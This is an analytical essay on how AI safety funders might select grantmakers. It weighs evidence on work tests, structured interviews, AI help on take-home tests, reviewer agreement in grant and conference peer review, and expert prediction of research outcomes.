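For general ability tests, the studies behind the 1998 figure had an average observed correlation of 0.28. A reasonable correction for unreliable performance ratings raised this to 0.36, and a second correction, for range restriction, raised it to 0.51. Sackett's team dropped the second correction, added other data and reached 0.31.

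The validity estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. The old figure of 0.54 came from a 1974 review. The new one comes from a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies, 53 of which tested current employees. The average observed correlation was 0.26, and correcting for unreliable measures of performance raised it to 0.33.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed the revision in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, arguing that range restriction can matter in studies of current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, but only if the original hiring method correlated at more than 0.7 with the test and the employer hired no more than about a tenth of applicants. They thought it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

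Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object to the ranking in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. Only some of its figures are corrected for range restriction, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction. The ranking also compares abilities, such as general intelligence, with formats, such as interviews, even though interviews can include questions that test intelligence. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. They defend both comparisons and say most of the criticisms are unrelated to their cautious approach to corrections.

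*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) offers some independent support for the revision on the narrower question of how large the corrections should be. Steel and Fariborzi examined 649 validity figures for ability tests from four periods and found that corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about 75% of cases. Ability tests also predict less than they used to, which they think is because employers increasingly require degrees, so the people who apply for a given job have become more alike in ability.

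This probably applies to grantmaking, which attracts highly educated applicants. But the commentary *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* criticises the revision for ignoring the complexity of jobs, and grantmaking is a complex job. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still argues for ability tests. A funder doesn't need to settle the argument, because other methods seem able to replace ability tests. When Sackett and colleagues combined six hiring methods, the validity was 0.61 with an ability test and 0.56 without one. It also shouldn't read much into the gap between structured interviews and work samples, which depends a good deal on which studies are included. The two meta-analyses behind the interview figure gave 0.37 and 0.45.

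Range restriction also makes it hard for a funder to check its own tests. If a test has a validity of 0.3 and the funder hires the top tenth of scorers, the correlation between test scores and true performance among those hires will be only about 0.13, and unreliable performance ratings will lower it further. A manager who looks at ten recent hires will probably conclude that the scores meant nothing. The same effect may explain part of Hunt's finding about résumés. If staff had already screened out the weakest résumés, the remaining ones would have differed less, and so would have predicted test scores less well than across the whole pool.

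A funder could get some evidence about a new test by giving it to current grantmakers, as researchers did in most of the studies above. If the people whose judgment colleagues trust most don't score well, either the test or the colleagues' opinion must be wrong. This works best with a test unlike the one those grantmakers passed to get their jobs.

### How much a test helps in a thin pool

The value of a test depends on how many candidates the employer can choose between. The expected performance of the people hired, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, equals the test's validity multiplied by their average test score:

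$$\text{expected performance of hires} = r \times \text{average test score of hires}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of candidates score 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on average. At a validity of 0.3, they will perform about 0.53 standard deviations better than the average candidate. The top half score 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and will perform about 0.24 better, so the test is less than half as useful to an employer that has to hire half its candidates as to one that hires the top tenth.

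A funder can easily overestimate how selective it is. Suppose it receives 50 applications for five technical jobs, but only ten applicants know enough about AI safety to do the work. The funder is then choosing five people from ten, rather than the top tenth of 50. The five hires will be about 0.22 standard deviations better than the average of those ten. If the funder needs all ten, the test can't improve its choice.

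Finding more qualified applicants may then help more than improving the test. If the funder replaces its test with one whose validity is 0.42, the average for structured interviews, hiring the top half gives a gain of 0.34 instead of 0.24. If it keeps the old test but doubles the number of qualified applicants, it can hire the top quarter and gain 0.38, provided the extra applicants are as good on average as the others.

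Muehlhauser thought it plausible that 26% of the 58 best performers in Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, and three of the five people hired, wouldn't have applied without the organization's personal encouragement. None of the 58 came from cold outreach. So encouraging people the funder already knew worked well, but it would also tend to bring in more people who share the funder's outlook.

A high passing standard also rejects many people who would have been excellent. If a test has a validity of 0.3, only about 22% of the candidates who would perform in the top tenth on the job also score in the top tenth on the test. Hunt accepts this kind of loss because she thinks it is generally better to lose someone who might have fitted than to hire without the right information. The loss is harder to accept in a field where employers sometimes finish a hiring round without filling the job.

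### Which parts of research taste a test can reach

Coefficient Giving expected its 2025 technical test to take six to eight hours. In that time, a candidate can read an unfamiliar piece of research, work out which assumptions it depends on and explain where it might fail. The test therefore assesses what Nanda calls the conceptual framework, and whether the candidate can reason with it in writing.

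A work test can also show how a candidate prioritises. For example, the funder could provide a research plan with fifteen open questions and ask the candidate to investigate the two that matter most to the plan's chance of success. A weak candidate might spend three hours checking a statistical detail that doesn't affect the outcome, while a strong one might notice that the whole plan relies on access to a model that no company has agreed to share.

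Tests are too short to show some parts of taste, such as choosing a good research problem, which involves months of reading, false starts and conversations. They also leave out most of active grantmaking, because no written exercise includes a researcher whose ambitions the candidate can raise, as Mendel raised Jason Gross's. Lawsen thinks Coefficient's process simulates parts of the job very well, and has offered to talk candidates through what the tests do and don't capture.

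Updating on new evidence is a partial exception. A funder could ask the candidate for an initial judgment, then send them a new experimental result and ask whether it changes their mind. This would catch someone who ignores the result or overreacts to it. But it is much easier to give up an opinion formed two hours ago than an agenda one has defended to colleagues for a year.

Candidates also try harder on a test than most people do on an ordinary working day. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what someone can do with full effort, from typical performance, what they do over a longer period. In Project A, a 1980s US Army research programme, soldiers did set tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer recorded which steps they got right. According to *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, general ability had a validity of 0.65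 for soldiering proficiency in this research, but only 0.15 for ratings by supervisors and peers.

Part of that gap presumably reflects effort, and part reflects how raters form their opinions. The difference could be large for a grantmaker, because a candidate who investigates one proposal brilliantly for a day may skim the fortieth proposal of the month.

Few candidates have done the job before, and Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and job-knowledge tests don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired. Candidates for grantmaking can already read papers and write arguments, so a funder can test those skills. Rejecting someone for not knowing how to structure a grant makes less sense, because a colleague could teach them that in a few weeks.

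### Interviews about research agendas

An interview lets the funder ask why a candidate believes something and keep asking until the candidate has no more reasons to give. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers on a common scale. In an unstructured interview, the conversation follows no fixed plan. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled 245 results covering 86,311 people and found that validity depends on both the content of the questions and how interviewers conduct the conversation. In the table above, structured interviews have more than twice the validity of unstructured ones.

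Interviews about research tend to be unstructured. After an enjoyable hour arguing about interpretability, an interviewer may be impressed by a candidate who is merely fluent or agrees with them. Open Philanthropy uses interviews to complement its work tests rather than replace them, partly because it doesn't want to hire people just because the interviewers get along with them.

A structured interview could still go into depth. The interviewer might ask each candidate to name a research agenda they think gets too much money, make the best case for it, and say what result in the next two years would change their mind. A good scoring guide would give marks for stating the case in terms the agenda's supporters would accept and for naming a result that could realistically occur, but not for choosing an agenda the interviewer also dislikes.

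Follow-up questions can then test whether the candidate's conclusion depends on their stated reasons. Suppose a candidate supports interpretability because it might reveal when a model is deceiving its users. The interviewer could ask whether they would fund more or less of this work if a tool detected six deceptions out of ten. Either answer could be sensible. The candidate might want to fund improvements to a promising tool, or might worry that a company would rely on it and miss the other four. Someone who has memorised a favourable opinion of interpretability will find it harder to say what the result implies for funding.

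The interviewer can also ask about deferral. They could describe two leading experts who disagree about a monitoring technique, ask what the candidate would say to each, and listen for the kind of questioning that Lawsen describes.

Questions about past research can reveal things that a short test misses. Interviewers can ask about a research direction the candidate once believed in and later abandoned, including what evidence changed their mind and how long it took. The weakness is that candidates choose which story to tell and already know how it ended. Asking for details helps a little, because someone who really changed their mind can usually say which experiment first made them doubt the direction and what they tried before giving up.

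Scoring is the hardest part. An interviewer for an accounting job can write down the right answers in advance, but alignment researchers disagree about which agendas are promising. As a precaution, two interviewers with opposing views can score each answer separately before they discuss it. If both think a candidate argued well, the score is less likely to reflect agreement with the candidate's views. The funder can also choose agendas that divide its own staff, so that candidates can't rely on one opinion to please everyone.

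An interview and a work test together should predict job performance better than either alone. If their validities are 0.42 and 0.33 and their scores correlate at 0.3, an equally weighted average would have a validity of about 0.47. This assumes the funder's methods perform as well as the average in the meta-analyses, which is optimistic for questions without agreed answers.

### Help from AI

Language models make it harder to know whose reasoning a written test measures. A candidate working at home can ask one to summarise a technical paper, list the objections to a proposal or turn rough notes into a clear argument. Blind grading doesn't help, because the grader sees only the finished text. Coefficient Giving has used AI screening to detect applications that candidates drafted with AI, and take-home tests raise the same problem.

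The validity figures don't show how much this matters, because nobody in the underlying studies had help from a modern language model. The meta-analyses date from 1993 for job-knowledge tests, 2005 for work samples, and 1994 and 2014 for interviews.

Differences in AI help could make a work test less predictive. Suppose that a test has a validity of 0.33 when candidates work alone. If these differences account for half of the variation in scores and are unrelated to later performance, the validity falls to about 0.23. But they may be related to later performance, because grantmakers can use AI in their work too, and someone who gets good analysis out of a model and notices its mistakes may be better at the job. Banning AI would make the test less realistic and would mainly handicap the candidates who obey the ban.

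Tools that detect AI writing can cast suspicion on honest candidates. If 1,000 people write their own applications and a detector wrongly flags 2% of them, 20 people are affected. Coefficient promises that a person makes every decision, but this protects these candidates only if that person has another way to tell who wrote the text.

A funder could instead allow AI in the take-home test and then question candidates about what they submitted. The interviewer might ask why a candidate treated one objection as fatal and another as minor, or change an assumption and ask which conclusions still hold. Candidates who understood their own argument should be able to answer. Alternatively, the funder could hold part of the test in the office, as Open Philanthropy already allowed for at later stages. A supervised test has to be shorter, though, which leaves less time for reading and for choosing what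 to investigate.

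## Mock grant evaluations and the disagreement among graders

A mock grant evaluation is a work test in which the candidate assesses a real or invented proposal and recommends a decision. Grading the test requires deciding what a good recommendation looks like, which was the difficulty with Open Philanthropy's grant simulation in 2018.

No AI safety funder appears to have published a mock grant evaluation together with its marking guide, so the examples below are invented, except those with a cited source.

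### Four designs and their answer keys

In the simplest design, the candidate spends most of a day on one proposal. For example, a team might ask for $400,000 to build a probe (a small program that reads a language model's internal activity) that detects when the model is lying. The candidate reads the proposal and the main papers it cites, works out what would have to be true for the project to succeed, lists questions for the applicants and for outside experts, and recommends funding all of it, part of it or none. Graders have to mark the reasoning, because a candidate who tossed a coin would match the staff's yes-or-no decision half the time. The marking guide might give credit for noticing that the team plans to train the probe only on lies it has told the model to produce, which may involve different internal activity from lies the model tells without being asked.

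A funder can instead ask the candidate to rank ten short proposals. A grader can then count how many of the 45 pairs of proposals the candidate puts in the same order as the staff. The answer key is the staff's consensus ranking, ideally the average of rankings that several grantmakers made separately.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has software that would suit this design. Its recommenders draw a curve for each applicant showing how much each further dollar is worth, and a matrix shows where the recommenders disagree most. A commenter described the system under plex's forum post *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. The fund also lets people who aren't recommenders make "speculation grants" and gives them an incentive to predict what the recommenders will favour. This is close to grading people against a panel's consensus, although they don't know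 who will be on the panel.

A third option is to give candidates an application the funder has already decided on, with the result removed. Graders can compare the candidate's verdict with the funder's earlier decision or with what became of the project. The closest published model is *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), which uses data from an experiment in which 412 scientists re-reviewed 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency had funded half of these at the first attempt and turned the other half down. The experimenters replaced the applicants' names with invented ones and excluded reviewers who realised the names were fake. An AI safety funder would find its applications harder to disguise, because a candidate who knows the field may recognise a project from its subject alone.

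The NIH data suggest that an earlier funding decision is a poor standard for grading a candidate's evaluations. The original panels had given the funded proposals an average score of 1.9 and the others 3.9, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. Yet Forscher and colleagues found very few consistent differences between the proposals' average scores from new reviewers. Many qualified reviewers would have shared a candidate's disagreement with the agency's decision.

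Grading candidates against known outcomes seems more objective, but a failed project may still have been a sensible bet. Projects that never went ahead have no outcome, so this method can't show whether a candidate would have funded a good idea that everyone else rejected.

The last design asks the candidate to improve a weak proposal, as Mendel did when he encouraged Jason Gross to plan something larger. For example, the candidate might get a $60,000 request to test a monitoring tool on one small model, and write a page of advice to the applicants. Graders then mark the advice. They could also use a real proposal that a funder rejected and later accepted after revision, as happened with half of the NIH sample, and check whether the candidate suggests the changes the applicants made. This check would still reward advice that appealed to the original funder.

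### How far expert assessors agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated NIH's review process and collected 43 reviewers' judgments on the same group of 25 applications. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides for a talk at NIH, reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly below chance.

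Forscher's team estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three reviewers' scores and found that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they can count publications and past grants. They agreed much less about a proposal's significance, the criterion closest to research taste, and it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5 on that criterion.

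These NIH figures probably understate how well experts can tell proposals apart. Every application in the Pier experiment had eventually won funding, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains, and the same was true of Forscher's sample, so reviewers only had to separate good applications from excellent ones. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

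Reviewers agree much more in one large European programme. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports generally very high agreement among the experts who assess research proposals for the European Union, even before they discuss them. It suggests that this may be partly because the proposals are of high quality. If nearly every proposal deserves a high mark, reviewers will give similar marks whether or not they can tell which proposal is best.

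Machine learning is closer to alignment research than medicine is, and NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence later estimated that, after adjusting for how harshly each reviewer scored, half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share.

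The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted the same share at random. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if papers that a committee had marked as borderline count as agreement. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

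The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder that accepts a small share of proposals should worry more about this disagreement than about the overall figure.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The estimates come from a statistical model because ICLR didn't review its papers twice. The model probably underestimates disagreement slightly, since it predicts 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

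These reviewers all had a full proposal or a finished paper to read, whereas experts who judge short research ideas have less information. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed expert ratings of 98 AI research ideas, half written by people and half by AI, which Si and colleagues had collected for a 2025 study. Most ideas had only two or three ratings. Yu's team repeatedly split each idea's ratings into two groups at random and correlated the groups' averages across ideas. The average correlation was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) used the same ratings and also concluded that experts vary widely when they judge novelty.

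Having graders compare ideas in pairs may not reduce their disagreement much. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 experts compared pairs of research ideas, and those who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.60, which suggests considerably better agreement, so it isn't clear how well these experts agreed.

### Whether review scores predict outcomes

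Graders could disagree a lot and still, on average, pick the research that turns out best. Economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha argued in 2015 that NIH review scores do carry this kind of information, because grants with better scores went on to produce more publications and citations. A reanalysis of their data, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew the conclusion in its title. (A percentile score shows how an application ranked against others that the agency reviewed.)

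Both findings can be true. In a dataset of 10,000 grants, a correlation of 0.05 would be about five standard errors from zero, so there would be little doubt that it existed. Yet it would explain only 0.25% of the variation in results. A correlation this weak may be useful to an agency that hands out billions of dollars, but it won't help a funder decide whether one candidate judged one proposal correctly.

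According to the reanalysis, people generally agree that reviewers can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones, but how well they can choose among the sound ones remains in doubt. Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 had been cited seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores and citations correlated at only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The scores did predict citations among 680 rejected papers that had eventually appeared elsewhere. Range restriction may explain part of this difference, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. Citations also measure popularity better than importance. Even so, the result suggests that reviewers recognise weak work more easily than outstanding work.

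Choosing proposals for a mock evaluation is therefore difficult. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Graders will mostly agree on the right answer for a badly flawed proposal, but most candidates will also get it right. A strong proposal is a better test of taste, but graders may not agree on what the candidate should have said.

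### How many gradings a test needs

Averaging several gradings cancels out some of the disagreement. If one grading has a reliability of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ independent gradings:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, four gradings give a reliability of $0.8/1.6 = 0.5$, and sixteen give $3.2/4 = 0.8$. Yu's team used the formula to estimate the reliability of the full set of novelty ratings, since each half of a split contains only half of them. The correlation of 0.262 between halves becomes $0.524/1.262$, or 0.415, though with so few ratings the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.61.

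We don't know how reliable one grading in a mock grant evaluation is. The studies above measure agreement about proposals and papers, but a grader in a hiring round marks a candidate's assessment of a proposal. Graders may agree more about the assessment, because they can at least see whether the candidate understood the proposal and wrote clearly. Estimates of reliability for one reviewer of a proposal or paper range from about 0.08 in Forscher's data to about 0.5 in Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS. Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier grant studies with values between 0.17 and 0.37. For one grading in a mock evaluation, 0.2 is a cautious guess.

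The last column of the table gives the chance that the better of two randomly chosen candidates gets the higher score, assuming ability and scores follow a bell curve.

| Independent gradings | Reliability | Better candidate scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 85% |

A test with one proposal and two graders does worse than the second row, because the two gradings aren't independent when both graders see the candidate working on the same subject. Someone who wrote a thesis on probes will look good to both graders if the proposal is about probes.

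Suppose lasting differences in ability account for a fifth of the variation in single gradings, the fit between the candidate and the particular proposal for two fifths, and the grader's own quirks for the other two fifths. Two graders marking the same answer would then give a reliability of 0.25, and adding more graders could not raise it above 0.33. Four proposals with a different grader for each would give 0.50, compared with 0.29 for four graders on one proposal. If these proportions are roughly right, a funder that can get four gradings per candidate should spread them over four shorter tasks.

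A candidate given shorter tasks, such as four proposals with less than two hours for each, may have time only for first impressions. One compromise is to set one long evaluation and three or four short ones.

Each extra grading also takes staff time. If 60 candidates take the test and each grading takes half an hour, grading every test twice would take 60 hours, and sixteen times would take 480. That would be far too much for a team as small as Coefficient's. The team could grade every test twice and then get extra gradings for candidates close to the pass mark.

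### Disagreement about alignment research itself

Alignment researchers disagree about which kinds of work could reduce risk from AI at all, whereas grant reviewers in medicine share at least a rough idea of what a successful project would look like.

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers about 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. Respondents rated each area they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

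Experts largely agreed about the importance of overseeing and monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nine experts rated its importance, with an average of 4.67 and a variance of 0.50. The only ratings that fit those figures are seven 5s, one 4 and one 3.

Feature and circuit analysis was one of the most divisive areas. This branch of interpretability tries to identify the concepts a neural network represents and the connections that process them. Its importance ratings averaged 3.43 with a variance of 2.95, higher than the 2 we would expect if people picked their ratings at random. Two sets of seven ratings fit these figures: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Either way, at least two experts strongly agreed that the area matters and at least one strongly disagreed. A candidate who recommended a large grant for circuit analysis could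 get top marks from one of these experts and fail with another.

Not all interpretability research divided the experts. The area "validating and applying interpretability methods" had one of the lowest variances in the survey. Experts who disagree about whether circuit analysis matters may still agree that someone should check whether interpretability tools work.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is small. Only 53 of the 515 researchers they invited took part, and they left 29 areas out of the rankings because too few people had rated them. When an area has seven ratings, one unusual respondent can change the variance a lot. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check whether they favoured their own work.

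### The dispute over conceptual work

Graders disagree more sharply about conceptual alignment research, in which researchers use argument and mathematics to work out what could go wrong with AI systems far more capable than today's. In empirical alignment research, they run experiments on existing models. Supporters of conceptual work argue that nobody can foresee the most dangerous failures, so research with quick experimental feedback will tend to miss them. Sceptics reply that conceptual research is very hard to check, because the mathematics in a paper may be correct but have nothing to do with real AI systems.

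In the review of funders, plex sides with the conceptual researchers. Plex accuses Coefficient Giving of relying too much on "legible signals of worthiness" and of funding a lot of work that can't scale to superintelligence, and urges it to hire some of the rare people who can "evaluate conceptual research on technical merit" instead of going by credentials. Plex also criticises Longview Philanthropy and Manifund. Longview's published examples of grants seemed reasonable to plex but didn't show exceptional taste. Manifund gives chosen people budgets to grant as they see fit, and some of its choices struck plex as very bad.

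A commenter on Manifund's side defended two of the people plex had criticised. The commenter said that Manifund was less pessimistic about AI than plex and some others on the forum, and challenged plex to judge the two people by their grants rather than their "vibe". One of them hadn't made any grants yet, and plex answered that the other's grants didn't look especially good value. By then, plex and the commenter were arguing more about AI itself than about how to recognise good judgment. A Longview grantmaker agreed that there wasn't much public evidence that Longview's work was useful, and offered to share more with people seriously considering large donations.

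After three calls with Coefficient, plex thought the organization could fund the kind of work the post had called for, but that most of its grantmakers still lacked the necessary technical understanding, though some, including Mendel, had a fair amount. When people wish his team would fund something, Mendel tells them it may lack the expertise to distinguish good proposals from bad in that area. A colleague said that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those subjects much less well.

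These replies support plex's claim that a funder's choices depend on what its staff understand, but they don't show that conceptual work deserves more money. In the survey, two theoretical areas, embedded agency and decision theory, averaged 3.55 and 3.70 for importance, well below oversight of agents. But the survey counted any harm that killed more than 100 people as severe, so someone who worries mainly about superintelligence might not accept its ratings as a guide to what deserves money.

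### Whether the test rewards agreement with staff

If a mock evaluation is a ranking test with staff consensus as the answer key, it selects people who agree with the current staff, because the score measures agreement. If the staff underrate conceptual work, a candidate who rates it correctly will lose marks.

Graders may disagree when they mark a candidate's reasoning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked expert scientists to judge individual comments from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. For comments by human reviewers, two experts agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the comment was correct, but only 60.2% of the time on how significant it was. Graders might likewise agree that a candidate's objection is true but disagree about whether it justifies rejecting the proposal, a judgment that draws on their own views of the field.

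The figure for correctness is less impressive than it looks, because if nearly all the comments are correct, two experts will usually agree even if neither can spot the wrong ones. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was only 0.12 for correctness and 0.34 for significance. Graders may therefore rarely disagree about marks for correctness, but those marks may not separate the candidates much.

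Grantmakers at one funder discuss proposals together for years. This makes them more like the NIH panels, whose members agreed with each other after discussion but not with other panels, than like graders who have never met. The test may therefore reward candidates for conforming to the staff's common view. If staff disagree with each other as much as reviewers usually do, though, they have no common view to match, and the test rewards luck more than conformity.

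A funder could mistake this shared outlook for evidence that the test works. If 20% of the variation in a grader's marks reflects the quality of the answer, 30% reflects opinions that the whole team shares, and 50% is specific to the grader, then the marks of two graders on the team will have a correlation of 0.5. That looks respectable, but only 40% of the variation they share reflects quality. Cortes and Lawrence write that "Consistency does not imply correctness." If both of their committees had judged papers by the number of references, they would have agreed perfectly.

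A funder could check whether candidates who share its staff's opinions get higher marks. Before the test, it could ask candidates for their opinions on ten contested questions, such as whether circuit analysis deserves more money, and hide the answers from the graders. It could then compare each candidate's agreement with the staff to their marks. With 100 candidates, a correlation of 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. It would show the funder how few dissenters pass its test, but it wouldn't prove that the graders were biased, because the staff may be right and the best candidates may have reached the same conclusions for good reasons.

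### Ways to reduce the problem

The easiest change is to grade candidates' reasons separately from their verdicts. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a researcher on the Pier experiment who was surprised that each reviewer scored consistently but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. A funder can avoid that conversion by asking graders whether the candidate found the main weaknesses and understood their consequences. Besides hiding the candidate's name, one person can remove the final recommendation from each answer before the graders read it. Removing the recommendation only partly works, since most arguments make their conclusion obvious.

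The funder could also plant mistakes in an invented proposal. For instance, the team might plan to test its lie detector on its training examples, or leave computing costs out of the budget. All the staff would agree that these are mistakes, whatever they think of interpretability. If the proposal also includes some unusual but sound choices, graders can see whether the candidate objects to everything. This method tests whether candidates can reject bad work, but it won't find someone who recognises an excellent idea that others overlook, and that person may be far more valuable to the funder.

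Using graders from opposed schools of thought is a more direct way to reduce the effect of shared opinions. With the same proportions as before, the average grade from two graders on the same team would correlate at 0.52 with the quality of the answer, and using eight would raise that only to 0.60. One grader from the team and one from a school whose opinions are unrelated would reach 0.58. A funder whose staff mostly favour empirical work could pay a conceptual researcher to grade some of the tests. Many of the people plex would like to see making grants don't want to leave research altogether, but a few days of grading might suit them.

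When two such graders disagree sharply about an answer, the funder shouldn't just average their marks. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that some disagreement is legitimate and that very high agreement can mean the reviewers are too alike to catch each other's mistakes. An answer that one school loves and the other hates may come from the kind of person the team lacks. The funder could interview that candidate and ask about the disputed point.

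Training the graders seems less promising. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation to get either one general feedback report or two individual ones. The 2026 study cites a reliability of 0.29 for a single reviewer at a Norwegian funder, even after an intervention meant to raise agreement. It also found that stable differences between reviewers, such as some being harsher than others, accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement, so correcting for harsh graders would not achieve much.

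A mock evaluation can also ask candidates who reject a proposal to write the best case for it, as in the interview question about research agendas, and supporters of that kind of research can mark the result. In a stricter version, ten supporters would each read the candidate's statement alongside one by a real supporter and guess which was which. If the candidate understood the view well, about five would guess wrong. The staff's own opinion of the proposal doesn't affect this score. The funder would have to supervise the exercise, because a language model can write a convincing statement of almost any well-known position.

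A candidate can explain a view perfectly and still be wrong to reject it, so this tests understanding more than judgment. It might also exclude some of the people plex wants funders to hire. plex suspects that the people who best understand the conceptual problems are often bad at explaining the case for empirical work in terms its supporters would accept, which would make Coefficient's staff take them less seriously. If so, they would do badly on this part of the test, and the funder would have to decide whether to hire someone who understands a neglected area but can't explain what their future colleagues believe.

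## Experiments in which experts predict research results

A funder can avoid disagreements among its graders by asking candidates questions that experiments have already answered. It could describe two research ideas without their results and ask which worked better. Because the results determine the score, a candidate who disagreed with every member of staff could still get full marks.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

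Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave almost exactly this test to 25 researchers. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers that had compared both on at least three benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores), and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as better. In a typical case, a researcher might have to predict which of two methods of jailbreaking (getting a language model to break its safety rules) succeeds more often.

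The researchers judged 45 pairs from natural language processing. The pairs covered five topics, and each topic had its own five judges, most of whom had published on it. Each judgment took 9.1 minutes on average. The majority of the five picked the winner on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly worse than chance. Counting only the most accurate judge on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%. The language model GPT-4.1 reached 64.4% after Wen's team trained it further on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

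With only 45 pairs, we can't be confident that these three figures really differ. The 95% confidence intervals run from 35% to 63% for the majority, 45% to 73% for the best judges and 50% to 77% for the model. The model got seven more pairs right than the majority, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six if the two were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated.

The 60.0% figure also overstates the judges' accuracy, because Wen's team used the same pairs to choose the best judge and to score that judge. Each topic had nine pairs on average. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. So the best judges did no better than we would expect from the luckiest guessers.

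Individual judges agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is compatible with the majority doing so badly. Each judge's own vote helps decide the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. A figure of 75.1% means that any two judges agreed on between 55% and 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin-tossers.

Judges can also agree because they share a bad rule. If all five always prefer the more mathematical idea, and that idea wins half the time, they will agree on every pair and get half of them right. Adding more judges with the same habit won't improve their accuracy. Something like this may have happened, since Wen and colleagues report that people were often misled when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

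The experts might do better on other pairs. Wen and colleagues describe these 45 as a challenging subset, and their trained model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585. Both ideas in each pair were good enough to appear in a published comparison. Grantmakers also see much weaker proposals, which are easier to judge.

### How long the test would have to be

Suppose the funder sets a pass mark that a guesser would reach only 5% of the time, and wants a candidate who is right with probability $p$ to pass 80% of the time. The number of pairs it needs is roughly

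$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a candidate who is right 60% of the time, the top of the fraction is about 1.235 and the bottom is 0.1, so $n$ is about 153. The last column of the table assumes 9.1 minutes per pair, as in the experiment.

| Candidate's true accuracy | Pairs needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 94 |
| 60% | 153 | 23 |
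| 65% | 67 | 10 |
| 70% | 37 | 6 |

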